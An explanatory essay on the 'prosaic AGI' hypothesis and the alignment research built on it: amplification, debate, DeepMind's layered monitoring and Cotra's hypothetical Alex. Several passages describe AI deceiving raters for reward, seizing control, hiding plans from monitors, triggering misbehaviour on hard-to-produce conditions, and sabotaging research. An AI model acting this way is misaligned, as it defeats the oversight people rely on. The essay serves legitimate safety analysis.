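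Christiano thought the loss would be no worse than half, because he gave the world at least even odds of getting organised in the time alignment provided. Dai thought those odds were much too high. If they are one in ten, $P_2$ is only 28% and the value falls to 0.08. That would be a strong reason to work on coordination instead of alignment, but it matters much less to whether alignment researchers should start with prosaic AGI, since a later danger reduces the value of aligning any kind of AGI. Dai wanted other people to look for approaches that didn't rely on the same optimistic assumptions, and wasn't asking either side to stop.

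### If nobody can align it

Christiano had two replies to the claim that aligning prosaic AGI is infeasible. The first was that such claims are very hard to establish, because they have to rule out every possible method. Taylor noticed a similar difficulty with Christiano's own goal of being able to turn any powerful AI technique into an aligned one, since he would fail if even one technique couldn't be aligned.

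His second reply was that it would be extremely important to show convincingly that aligning prosaic AGI is infeasible. Nobody could then build prosaic AGI and quickly catch up on alignment afterward, so people would have to coordinate to prevent a catastrophe. AI researchers would probably want such strong evidence before they seriously considered another way of building AI. Research on prosaic alignment could therefore be worth doing even if it failed, as long as it showed clearly why.

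This reply depends on research producing either a solution or a clear obstruction. Christiano thought that well-defined problems in computer science usually lead to one or the other. Many are impossible, and many of the rest can be solved with a year or a few decades of work. He gave factoring large numbers as a rare exception. Dai expected instead that aligned systems would be possible but cost much more, for many unrelated reasons. A proof about one approach would then cover only a tiny part of what developers might build. Christiano partly conceded this in 2019, when he told AI Impacts that messier problems are less likely to be impossible and more likely to need a lot of work.

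He also explained there that the quality of the evidence mattered so much to him because he expected better evidence to change minds. As he understood MIRI, its researchers believed that the problem was already known to be hard, so they concluded from the wider field's indifference that people couldn't be persuaded. Christiano wasn't yet persuaded himself, so that indifference didn't surprise him. He said he might become almost as pessimistic as MIRI if the problem proved insoluble and no clearer argument ever appeared.

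Ten years after the essay, researchers have found neither a general solution nor an obstruction that the field accepts. This slightly favors Dai's expectation over Christiano's, although Christiano always allowed that a solvable problem might take decades.

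## Which safety agendas rest on the assumption, and what would break

Many safety researchers have followed Christiano's advice to start with the prosaic case, so whether their proposals work depends on how developers build AGI. Some proposals need only a system that learns from rewards, while others need a language model that writes out its reasoning in English. A new insight could therefore ruin one proposal and barely affect another.

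### Training on people's judgement

Christiano's team first used RLHF on video games and simulated robots, so it doesn't depend on language. It needs only a system whose behaviour a reward can change, and people who can tell good behaviour from bad. People lose that ability once a system is much better than they are at the task. Shah and colleagues give the example of someone trying to judge one of AlphaGo's moves.

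Christiano designed iterated amplification to get around this limit. It works like this:

1. Train a model, $A_1$, to answer questions as a person would.
2. Give the person a harder question and ten copies of $A_1$. She splits the question up, hands out the parts and combines the answers. This is *amplification*, and it is slow and expensive.
3. Train a new model, $A_2$, to give the combined answer directly. This is *distillation*.
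4. Repeat with ten copies of $A_2$, and so on.

With $H$ for the person, each round is

$$A_{n+1} = \text{Distill}\big(\text{Amplify}(H, A_n)\big).$$

If distillation loses nothing, $A_2$ does the work of 11 people, $A_3$ of 111 and $A_5$ of 11,111. At each stage, the person checks the new model with the help of ten copies of the previous one, so she never has to check a much stronger system alone. But flaws can build up. If each distillation had a 2% chance of adding a serious flaw that persists in later rounds, the chance of completing 20 rounds without one would be $0.98^{20} \approx 67\%$.

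The distillation step depends on how the AI works. Christiano told AI Impacts that he normally imagines distillation as learning something that does well on a reward the overseer defines. He could think of one substitute, an agent that simply wants money, which the overseer would pay based on a random sample of its work. Amplification therefore doesn't strictly need gradient descent, but it does need some way to make a system better at whatever the overseer rewards. Christiano also doubted that the final algorithm would resemble the pseudocode he could write for amplification in 2019.

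In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two copies of a model argue in front of a human judge, and training rewards the copy that wins. Suppose one copy claims that a calculation of about a million steps gives a certain result, and the other disagrees. The challenger asks for the value at the halfway point. If it disputes that value, the two copies next argue about the first half. Otherwise they argue about the second. Each round halves the disputed part, so after 20 rounds ($2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million) the judge has to check only one step.

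Debate works when the argument for a wrong conclusion contains at least one step that the judge can recognise as wrong. An argument about whether a new law will do more harm than good may not have such a step. Debate also needs two systems of roughly equal skill that give reasons people can follow. A language model gives such reasons naturally, but a system that chose good actions without being able to explain them would be no use as a debater.

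None of the three methods requires a transformer. This supports Christiano's claim that alignment proposals depend only weakly on architecture, though they depend heavily on training by reward.

### Imagining AGI built with today's methods

In 2022, two colleagues at Open Philanthropy asked what would happen if developers built transformative AI with almost no new techniques. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* describes a hypothetical company, Magma, that trains a single large network called Alex. Magma uses "human feedback on diverse tasks", meaning reinforcement learning on people's ratings and other performance measures. The tasks include programming, forecasting, games and writing novels.

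Cotra thought an AI takeover was more likely than not if three assumptions all held. The first is that companies race to build the most powerful models they can. The second is that the training method works all the way up to automated science, with changes only to the model's size and the tasks it trains on. The third is that companies work hard on everyday safety but take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover.

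Her argument starts from the systematic mistakes people make when they judge a model's work. Suppose they would rate a deceptive answer above an honest one on 20 of 1,000 tasks. On those 20 tasks, a model that is always honest earns less reward than one that works out what the raters will approve of. Training therefore favours the second model, though the two look equally well behaved. Alex also understands how Magma trains it, so it can work out when honesty earns more reward.

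Magma then sets many copies of Alex to work on research that people can no longer follow in detail. At that point, Alex may get more reward by seizing control of it than by pleasing the people who give it. If people stopped an attempt and penalised it, Cotra thought Alex would probably learn to be more patient.

Cotra defended only the step from the assumptions to the takeover. She called the assumption about the training method plausible but didn't argue for it. This assumption is close to the frozen-methods claim, since it holds the overall training strategy fixed. She also said she mainly expected slower progress than in this scenario, with more specialised models that kept learning from their work.

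The scenario still describes the methods fairly well. Companies do train general models by RL on a wide range of tasks. For mathematics and code, they mostly use computer-calculated rewards, which Cotra's "other metrics" allowed for. A model can exploit a badly written test much as Alex exploits a careless rater. But Alex continues to train after Magma deploys it, while the leading models of 2026 have fixed weights during use.

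Holden Karnofsky called this sort of exercise *nearcasting*, which means answering strategic questions on the assumption that the key events happen very soon, or in a world much like today's. His *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022) applied it to alignment, drawing on conversations with Christiano, Cotra and the researcher Carl Shulman. He thought the exercise was most useful for the scenarios with the least time to prepare, which are also the most likely to resemble the present. He also hoped people would repeat it every few years and learn from how their answers changed.

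A nearcast in 2026 has to cover written chains of thought that developers can monitor and agents whose access to tools they can restrict. Neither was an important part of commercial AI in the summer of 2022. So a plan based on current methods can need substantial revision even without a paradigm shift.

### How DeepMind gets from the assumption to a plan

Google DeepMind's safety plan of April 2025 is a nearcast by a company that might build the system itself. Shah and colleagues assume that learning and search at large scale will remain the main way to make AI more capable, and they think it plausible that very powerful AI will arrive by 2030. Because the company might therefore need safety measures at short notice, they take what they call an "anytime" approach, made up mostly of measures that developers could quickly add to the way they already train and run models.

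The drawback of that choice is that some other kinds of research could offer stronger guarantees, though nobody knows whether they will be ready in time. Shah and colleagues still recommend investing in several of them as longer bets, including *agent foundations* (the theory of how ideal agents reason and act) and formal mathematical methods.

The rest of the plan follows from the role of learning and search. Both need a signal of whether an action is good, and people can't supply one for systems that surpass them. DeepMind therefore concentrates on *amplified oversight*, which uses AI to help people judge AI. It aims for a signal as good as a person could give if she understood all of the system's reasons and had unlimited time to think. DeepMind's main example is debate.

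Even a perfect signal would leave two difficulties. It covers only what the system does in training, and it is expensive.

The plan relies on *robust training* to handle the gap between training and use. Developers look for inputs that make the model misbehave and then train on those. Christiano told AI Impacts that this can fail if a model misbehaves only under a condition that is easy to recognise but hard to produce. For example, the model might wait until it sees the two prime factors of a particular 600-digit number. Testers can't find the factors, so they never see the bad behaviour, but the model can quickly check them if they ever appear.

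He suggested two remedies. Testers could show that the model would misbehave in some conceivable situation without constructing that situation, or they could look inside the model for the condition itself. He found both plausible but said MIRI's researchers thought neither addressed the real problem.

To reduce the expense, the plan uses monitoring in layers. A cheap monitor looks at everything and passes the suspicious cases to a better one. Suppose full oversight costs 1,000 times as much as the cheap monitor, which passes on one action in 1,000. The average cost per action, in units of the cheap monitor's cost, is

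$$1 + 0.001 \times 1{,}000 = 2,$$

instead of 1,000. The weakness is that the better monitor never sees a harmful action that the cheap one lets through.

DeepMind also plans for the case where all this fails and the model is misaligned. Its engineers would then treat the model like an employee they don't trust, limiting its access, logging what it does and running it in a sealed environment. This part of the plan depends least on how the system works, because these restrictions don't require the model to be a transformer. However, they only contain the system and don't improve its goals.

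### What the plan leaves for later

Preparing for a risk very early can produce the wrong remedy, because nobody yet knows which capabilities will create the risk or how. Shah and colleagues therefore postpone work on risks that would require capabilities not yet in sight. They expect to see those capabilities coming because they assume that AI won't improve in large, sudden jumps while developers add compute and research effort gradually. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time if AI speeds up the research.

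Goal drift is the most important risk they postpone. A model with very powerful reasoning could improve its own concepts while people are using it, and its old goals might not fit the new concepts. For example, a model trained to serve a customer's interests might conclude that a person is really a series of short-lived selves who want different things. Its original goal doesn't specify which of those selves counts as the customer. AI safety researchers call this sort of problem an *ontological crisis*.

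Shah and colleagues write that such changes, if large enough, could undo any safety that came from training. That would include any safety gained through RLHF, amplification and debate. They considered the risk remote based on evidence from 2020 to 2024, some of which has since weakened. They do plan for the related case in which a model learns the wrong goal in training and this becomes apparent only in an unfamiliar situation.

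Shah and colleagues also postpone the risks of AI that edits its own weights, which they didn't expect in the foreseeable future, though models had done this in small experiments by November 2026. They postpone superintelligence too, partly because it would involve forming new concepts from context alone, but they note that people can already do this. An AI that learned on the job as well as a person does might therefore fall partly outside the plan, even if its builders used only known methods.

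The plan to prevent misuse assumes that dangerous abilities will appear in frontier models from a few large developers, who can restrict access to them. If Byrnes is right that someone could train a human-level AI on a gaming graphics card, development would not be limited to a small group that could control access.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that if their main assumption fails because progress stalls, much of their research will matter less, but the danger will also be smaller. A paradigm shift would be worse, because many of their plans "will no longer be appropriate" and they would have to fundamentally reconsider their approach.

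DeepMind's definition of the paradigm is too broad to tell them when to revise their plan. A new learning algorithm would fit the definition, yet it might produce a system that doesn't reason in text and keeps changing, and several of their techniques would fail on that system. DeepMind would do better to track whether the conditions each technique needs still hold.

### What each technique needs

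Here is a rough guide to those needs. "Any trained system" means anything whose behaviour developers can shape with examples or rewards.

| Technique | What it needs | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits and sealed environments | Any software, trained or not | A system that can break out, or that anyone can build at home |
| Learning from human feedback | Any trained system | Work that people can't judge |
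| Iterated amplification | Any trained system | Questions that don't divide into easier ones |
| Robust training | Any trained system | Learning that continues after the tests |
| Debate | Any trained system in principle, a language model in practice | Reasons that people can't follow |
| Reading a network's internal workings | Usually a network trained by gradient descent | A design with a different internal structure |
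| ARC's plan to detect structure as training creates it | Gradient descent, or another gradual process that researchers can follow | Abilities that the system acquires outside training |
| Training on written principles | A language model | A system that doesn't learn what words mean |
| AI monitors that read an agent's actions | A language model as the monitor | Actions too strange or too fast for the monitor to interpret |
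| Monitoring the chain of thought | Readable chains of thought | Reasoning that moves inside the network or becomes misleading |

The techniques near the top would probably survive most of the insights that sceptics say are missing, since LeCun's and Marcus's designs would still be trained systems. Those near the bottom are more fragile. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, so a technique can start to lose what it depends on even within the current paradigm.

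Developers can also damage this dependency. Shah and colleagues warn that if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor spots a bad plan, the model may learn to hide the plan and still carry it out, so they suggest keeping some monitors out of training.

### Whether work on present systems will carry over

Some critics think that most of this research will be useless when it matters. In 2022 Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, reviewed a long list of other researchers' plans and argued that nearly all of them missed the hard part, which he calls the *sharp left turn*. This is the point when an AI's abilities start to work far outside the conditions it trained in, but the training that made it behave well doesn't extend as far.

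An image classifier trained to detect collapsed lungs can learn to look for the drain doctors insert to treat them, because the drain is easier to see than the collapse. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman wanted such systems to notice when two features fit the training labels equally well, then ask people which one they meant. Soares thought this would be useful but couldn't see how it would help anyone choose the goals of an AI whose abilities had begun to generalise. His colleague Rob Bensinger compared the two problems to building a safe bridge and building a safe elevator. Gorman replied that nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, so researchers need a smaller version of the problem that they can study now.

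Soares made a partial exception for *interpretability*, the study of how networks work inside. He thought its tools would solve the hard part only if they still worked on difficult concepts after the left turn, the AI's design happened to make it easy to direct, and people understood the AI well enough to direct it. He also expected the theoretical work he favoured to take about a century at the pace of the previous decade.

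His objection doesn't depend on a new insight about intelligence. A sharp left turn could happen in a system built entirely with known methods, so the research could fail even if the assumption of prosaic AGI is correct.

Byrnes's objection does depend on a new insight, since he expects AGI to use a learning algorithm that nobody has found yet. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) revisits a scenario that was common in AI safety a decade or two ago, in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months, with very little compute. Without a technical breakthrough, the system would be badly misaligned. He complains that many researchers readily agree that AI algorithms may change in important ways, then answer every other question about the future as if they won't.

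In his scenario, developers would lose several advantages that language models give them. The system might not start from a large body of human writing or think in English, and there might be no series of weaker versions to practise on. But it would probably still learn partly from rewards, so researchers would still have to work out which rewards produce decent goals.

Christiano argued in 2016 and again in 2019 that even a quite different AGI would probably share some alignment problems with a prosaic one, so work such as amplification could still help. He told AI Impacts that he thinks of alignment as working out how to align one kind of algorithm after another, where the work for each is potentially different but overlaps a good deal.

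Christiano also gave an analogy that bears on Soares's objection. He thought people might well succeed in breeding a docile, friendly animal slightly smarter than themselves. MIRI's reply, as he understood it, was that no one could breed an animal that would *stay* friendly after a radical change in its intelligence or situation. He didn't see why anyone would need to, because the slightly smarter animal could help breed the next one, and each generation would have better help than the last.

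This reply works well if abilities grow in small steps. It is much weaker against a sharp left turn or Byrnes's small team, because in both cases the radical change comes before an intermediate generation can help. How well today's research carries over may therefore depend more on how suddenly AGI arrives than on whether it needs a new insight. DeepMind would have time to rewrite its plan if a new learning algorithm took ten years to mature, but even a plan written specifically for a familiar algorithm could fail if that algorithm improved enormously in a week.

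RLHF still worked when developers moved it to chatbots, which supports Christiano's view about modest changes. But there is little evidence either way on Soares's worry, because no AI has clearly gone through anything like a left turn.

Research on present systems can also provide evidence, even if the techniques don't last. Christiano said he would learn something important the first time a model behaved well only to win people's trust and betray them later, despite modest efforts to prevent it. Researchers can look for that behaviour in models far too weak to do much damage.

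### Handing the work to AI

If AI systems could do alignment research, today's methods would only have to work on those systems, not on the superintelligence that comes later. Shah and colleagues call this *bootstrapping*, with each generation of AI helping to align the next. Christiano describes his goal similarly.

Bootstrapping would also make prosaic alignment more useful in a world where AGI needs a new insight. If the first automated researchers are language models and they discover the missing idea, people would need to trust those models, which today's research could help with. The models could then work on aligning whatever systems the discovery leads to. But they would have to be aligned, not just contained. Containment might prevent visible harm without getting a model to do its best work. The model could also sabotage the research without people noticing, because new research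 is hard to check.

Cotra examined the AI companies' version of this plan in an interview with Wiblin, recorded in October 2025. The companies say they will deal with the risks by redirecting resources to alignment and security when the time comes. None had committed a particular share of its AI labour to this work, and a company in the middle of a race would be under great pressure to use nearly all of that labour to build better models.

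Results from 2026 suggest that AI can do much of the work in alignment research, but not yet the part that requires judgement. OpenAI's agents are good at monitoring training runs, which safety experiments also need. But models did badly when METR asked them to design evaluations, which is itself safety research. These tests measured ability, so they don't show whether a model would do honest work on a question whose answer nobody could check.

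Shah and colleagues expected AI to speed up safety and capability research at about the same rate in the near future, because both involve running experiments, building datasets and training reward models. They were less sure about the longer term. A difference in how much of the work AI can do would soon separate the two. If AI does a share $a$ of the work ten times faster and people do the rest at the old speed, the overall speed-up is

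$$\frac{1}{(1-a) + a/10}.$$

Suppose AI can take over 80% of capability research but only 60% of safety research, because safety researchers more often have to decide what is worth measuring. If AI does its share ten times as fast as people do, capability research would go about 3.6 times as fast and safety research about 2.2 times. To speed both up equally, a company would have to put more people or AI labour into safety, and extra AI labour might not help much if judgement is the bottleneck.

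## How "prosaic alignment" came to mean a style of research

AI safety researchers now often use "prosaic alignment" to mean experiments on existing models, whatever they believe about how AGI will arrive. When Christiano used the term in 2016, "prosaic" described the AGI, and he left open whether research on aligning it would involve experiments. The two senses overlap so much in practice that people sometimes use both in one argument without noticing.

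### A project on paper, 2016–2020

Some of the early work under this name involved no experiments at all. A forum post from 2019, *Tabooing 'Agent' for Prosaic Alignment*, treats AI development as a search by people who have a lot of computing power and very little understanding of intelligence. They start with a large set of possible models and some probability of drawing each one, and draw at random until a model passes a test. The chance of ending up with a particular model $m$ that passes is then

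$$P(m \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(m)}{\sum_{m' \text{ passes}} P(m')}.$$

The test can cover only a small fraction of the situations a model will face, so the model may pass and still fail later. A *benign* failure is random or stupid behaviour that does little harm. In a *malign* failure, the model competently does something its developers didn't want. In the post's example, developers pick a robot because it clears every simulated rubbish dump. At a real dump, it builds self-replicating nanobots that eat the rubbish and then the Earth. The post defines the prosaic alignment project as preventing every malign failure while also trying to eliminate benign ones.

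Suppose that each draw has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that passes the test and behaves well, and a one-in-four-million chance of producing one that passes and later fails malignly. The developers then have a 20% chance of ending up with a malign model. With more computing power they would find a passing model sooner, but the risk would still be 20%. To lower it, they would have to change the test, the set of models or the starting probabilities. This is an abstract form of Christiano's hypothesis, and researchers can reason about it without an actual model.

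In 2020 Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, published an overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI with the machine-learning methods of the time. For each proposal he asked whether people would want an AI to pursue the training objective, whether training would produce a model that pursued it, and whether the result could compete on cost and performance with rivals built with less care. Nobody had built the systems he was analysing, so his work was also theoretical.

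The same year, in *Thoughts on the Feasibility of Prosaic AGI Alignment?*, a self-described non-expert linked to Hubinger's overview and still used "prosaic" to describe the AGI. They argued that if scaling kept working and the richest companies adopted OpenAI's strategy, the first AGI would most likely be prosaic, and asked whether anyone could align it. One commenter gave an 80% chance that transformative AI would be prosaic, reasoning that GPT-3 had shown how many easy improvements remained.

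### The 2021 exchange

*Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* is an edited transcript of a September 2021 session in which Yudkowsky took questions from invited, mostly anonymous participants. He told them that the situation looked incredibly grim and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. Readers then argued in the comments about whether he was being fair to prosaic alignment, and they didn't all mean the same thing by the term.

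One commenter wrote that if superintelligence turns out to be roughly "GPT-17" plus reinforcement learning, then understanding models like GPT-3 is exceptionally important. They added that if superintelligence never happens, prosaic alignment is the only kind of alignment. Another commenter objected that this didn't follow from the original definition. As they understood it, Christiano's research was all about aligning superintelligence, and "prosaic" was never meant to imply "dumb". The first commenter replied that the term could apply to weaker systems as well.

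The objector was right about the 2016 essay, in which Christiano's example of a prosaic AGI was an automated organisation that manipulates governments. But the other reading is understandable, because "prosaic" ordinarily means commonplace, and the phrase "prosaic AI alignment" doesn't show what is commonplace. It can be read as "(prosaic AI) alignment", the alignment of AI built by familiar methods, or as "prosaic (AI alignment)", alignment research that is itself familiar or unambitious.

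In another thread, Adam Shimi complained that MIRI's leaders dismissed everyone else's work. He claimed that hardly anyone outside a small group at MIRI thought prosaic alignment was impossible, and that the opinions of researchers who work with neural networks should count for more. He later apologised for his tone and framing, but not for the underlying concerns. One commenter suggested that he was combining two debates, over how hard alignment is and how powerful prosaic techniques are. When another commenter, Ben Pace, asked how prosaic alignment work would lead to success, Shimi's examples included John Wentworth's hypothesis that neural networks learn much the same abstractions as people. Wentworth had reached that idea through formal theory, so Shimi apparently thought the work had to concern neural networks but didn't have to be mainly experimental.

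### Separating the two senses

Christiano's career shows that a researcher can hold the hypothesis without always working in the style. In *AMA* (2021), an online question session, he explained that he had left OpenAI largely because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work. He still approved of experiments, and had spent much of his time at OpenAI getting a team started on aligning its most advanced models. He wanted such teams for two reasons. Alignment might fail because people did a poor job under pressure, and a team with practical experience would do a better one. If alignment did need big new ideas, these teams would be important for testing and adopting them.

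At ARC, the research centre he founded, he worked on theory, hoping to find an algorithm that looks, on paper, as if it should just work for powerful machine-learning systems. He put the chance that this was possible at about 50%, and said most people around him thought it much less likely. He had changed his style of research but kept his hypothesis, since he was still trying to align AI built by machine learning.

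Other researchers run experiments that don't depend on the prosaic AGI hypothesis. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three ideas of alignment. One, under the heading "The Prosaic View of Capable AI", is that an AI is aligned if it reliably does what people want. The paper's examples include training a language model to follow instructions and reducing how often it makes things up. A company would want both even if AGI were impossible. The other two ideas are that AI shouldn't worsen harmful social trends and that it shouldn't take over.

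Jha and colleagues argue that these aims can conflict. A model that makes fewer factual mistakes is more reliable, but it is also more competent, which someone worried about takeover may not want without other safeguards. So an experiment can succeed as prosaic alignment research while making a prosaic AGI harder to control.

Byrnes expects a shift to "brain-like AGI", and his work doesn't depend on the prosaic AGI hypothesis or on experiments with existing models. He argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that aligning brain-like AGI will be much harder than most researchers who focus on language models think, though not quite as hard as Yudkowsky thinks.

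| | Experiments on existing models | Mostly theory |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes AGI will be prosaic | The OpenAI team that Christiano helped start, as he described its purpose | Christiano's work at ARC; Hubinger's overview |
| Doesn't assume it | Training models to follow instructions or make fewer factual mistakes | Byrnes's work on brain-like AGI; MIRI's theory of ideal agents |

Some organisations don't fit neatly into one row. A participant in Yudkowsky's 2021 discussion described Redwood Research, then a couple of months old, as a place for experiments that people like Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky would all consider obviously valuable. Those three disagree about a lot, so an experiment that appeals to all of them probably doesn't depend much on Christiano's assumptions.

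### Why the meaning shifted

Language models probably explain much of the change. Methods such as debate and amplification work best with an AI that can discuss hard questions, and no system could do that in 2016. Once language models could, anyone who accepted Christiano's hypothesis had a strong reason to experiment on them, because they might be early versions of AGI. People who just preferred experiments to theory were soon doing similar work. A newcomer could then learn the term from the research without reading the hypothesis.

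In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider an AGI trained like the most capable models of the time. They argue that it could learn to deceive people for reward and to seek power in pursuit of goals its developers never intended, and they review emerging evidence for these properties. The prosaic AGI hypothesis makes evidence from existing models relevant to the AGI they are worried about.

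AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?* goes from the hypothesis to the style in three sentences:

1. It defines prosaic alignment as research that assumes AGI will arrive without fundamentally new ideas or "unknown unknowns", in Christiano's words.
2. It restates this as the assumption that existing techniques are enough "if scaled far enough". This is narrower, because Christiano also allowed for years of engineering and changes of design.
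3. It concludes that the research is therefore often "relatively concrete and empirical", and tests proposals on existing systems.

The third sentence follows from the first only if we also assume that researchers can learn something useful about AGI from results on existing systems. The word "often" keeps the definition accurate because it leaves room for theoretical work such as Christiano's. But a reader who remembers only the last sentence will think that prosaic alignment means experiments.

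The dates of the known uses fit this explanation fairly well. The posts from 2019 and 2020 use the original sense, and the looser one appears in comments from 2021, the year after GPT-3. However, Christiano and his colleagues had run RLHF experiments on video games in 2017, so the chance to experiment didn't change the word's meaning by itself. The everyday meaning of "prosaic" could also have produced the shift, even without language models. So could the argument with MIRI, if people on both sides wanted a short name for the work that MIRI wasn't doing. A few posts aren't enough to tell these causes apart.

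### Two arguments that switch senses

A commenter in the 2021 discussion tried to explain Yudkowsky's criticism through an analogy. Yudkowsky is worried about ageing, and a crowd of people say they agree with him and propose to cure cancer with "prosaic radiotherapy techniques". He tells them that ageing will still kill everyone unless somebody makes a big theoretical breakthrough. Others in the thread summed up his position as "Prosaic Alignment Is Doomed". Put together, the argument against prosaic alignment goes like this:

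1. Aligning AGI will take a theoretical breakthrough.
2. Prosaic alignment tries to do without one.
3. Therefore prosaic alignment will fail.

The second step is true only of the research style, and only of part of it. Christiano's hypothesis excludes fundamentally new ideas from building AGI, but not from the research that makes it safe. A deep new theory that made ordinary neural networks trustworthy would solve prosaic alignment in the original sense. The argument may still be a good objection to incremental work, but it doesn't show that a prosaic AGI can't be aligned.

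*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* is a more careful criticism. It argues that findings about today's models do little to refute pessimistic theories about AGI, because those theories are about different systems. This could be true even if AGI is prosaic, since the same methods at a much larger scale might produce a system quite unlike its predecessors. If the argument is right, it would be a serious problem for researchers who rely on experiments, but much less of one for Christiano's theoretical work.

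The 2021 claim that prosaic alignment is the only kind of alignment if superintelligence never happens, made in defence of prosaic work, is the opposite mistake. The claim is roughly true if "prosaic alignment" means alignment research on ordinary systems, since there would be no other systems to align. But it is false in Christiano's sense, because an AI no smarter than a person might depend on a learning algorithm that nobody has yet discovered, and aligning it wouldn't be prosaic alignment.

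The commenter defended the wider use of the term by arguing that whatever aligned GPT-17 would probably work on GPT-3 too. But someone who experiments on GPT-3 needs the methods that work there to still work on GPT-17. The hypothesis makes that more plausible but doesn't guarantee it, because a method that relies on people checking a model's answers may fail on a stronger model.

### What writers mean now

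Recent writers on AI safety forums seem to use "prosaic" for the style of research more often than for the hypothesis. In one proposal for "prosaic interpretability", empiricism is a key tenet and extensive theorising is suspect by default. Another writer contrasts prosaic alignment work with work on superintelligence, a contrast the objector rejected in 2021. In a discussion of whether current methods would prevent catastrophe, a commenter took "RLHF" as shorthand for prosaic methods in general.

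These few examples come almost entirely from LessWrong and related forums, so they are weak evidence of how the field as a whole uses the term, including in research surveys and training programmes. The paper by Jha and colleagues comes from a major machine-learning conference, but "prosaic" in their heading describes a view of capable AI and may just be the ordinary adjective.

People tend to return to the original sense when they define the term. In a forum discussion in December 2025, someone wanted a name for AI systems trained and scaffolded with existing techniques. Another participant suggested "prosaic AI", quoting Christiano and the AISafety.info definition in support, but noted that every technique becomes prosaic once it stops being new. The solution, offered as a joke, was to put a date in front of the word.

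It would be useful to attach a date to the word "prosaic". If somebody discovered a fundamentally new learning algorithm in 2030, the first AGI depended on it, and every company used it by 2035, researchers could then call their routine experiments on those systems "prosaic alignment", even though Christiano's 2016 hypothesis had turned out to be false.
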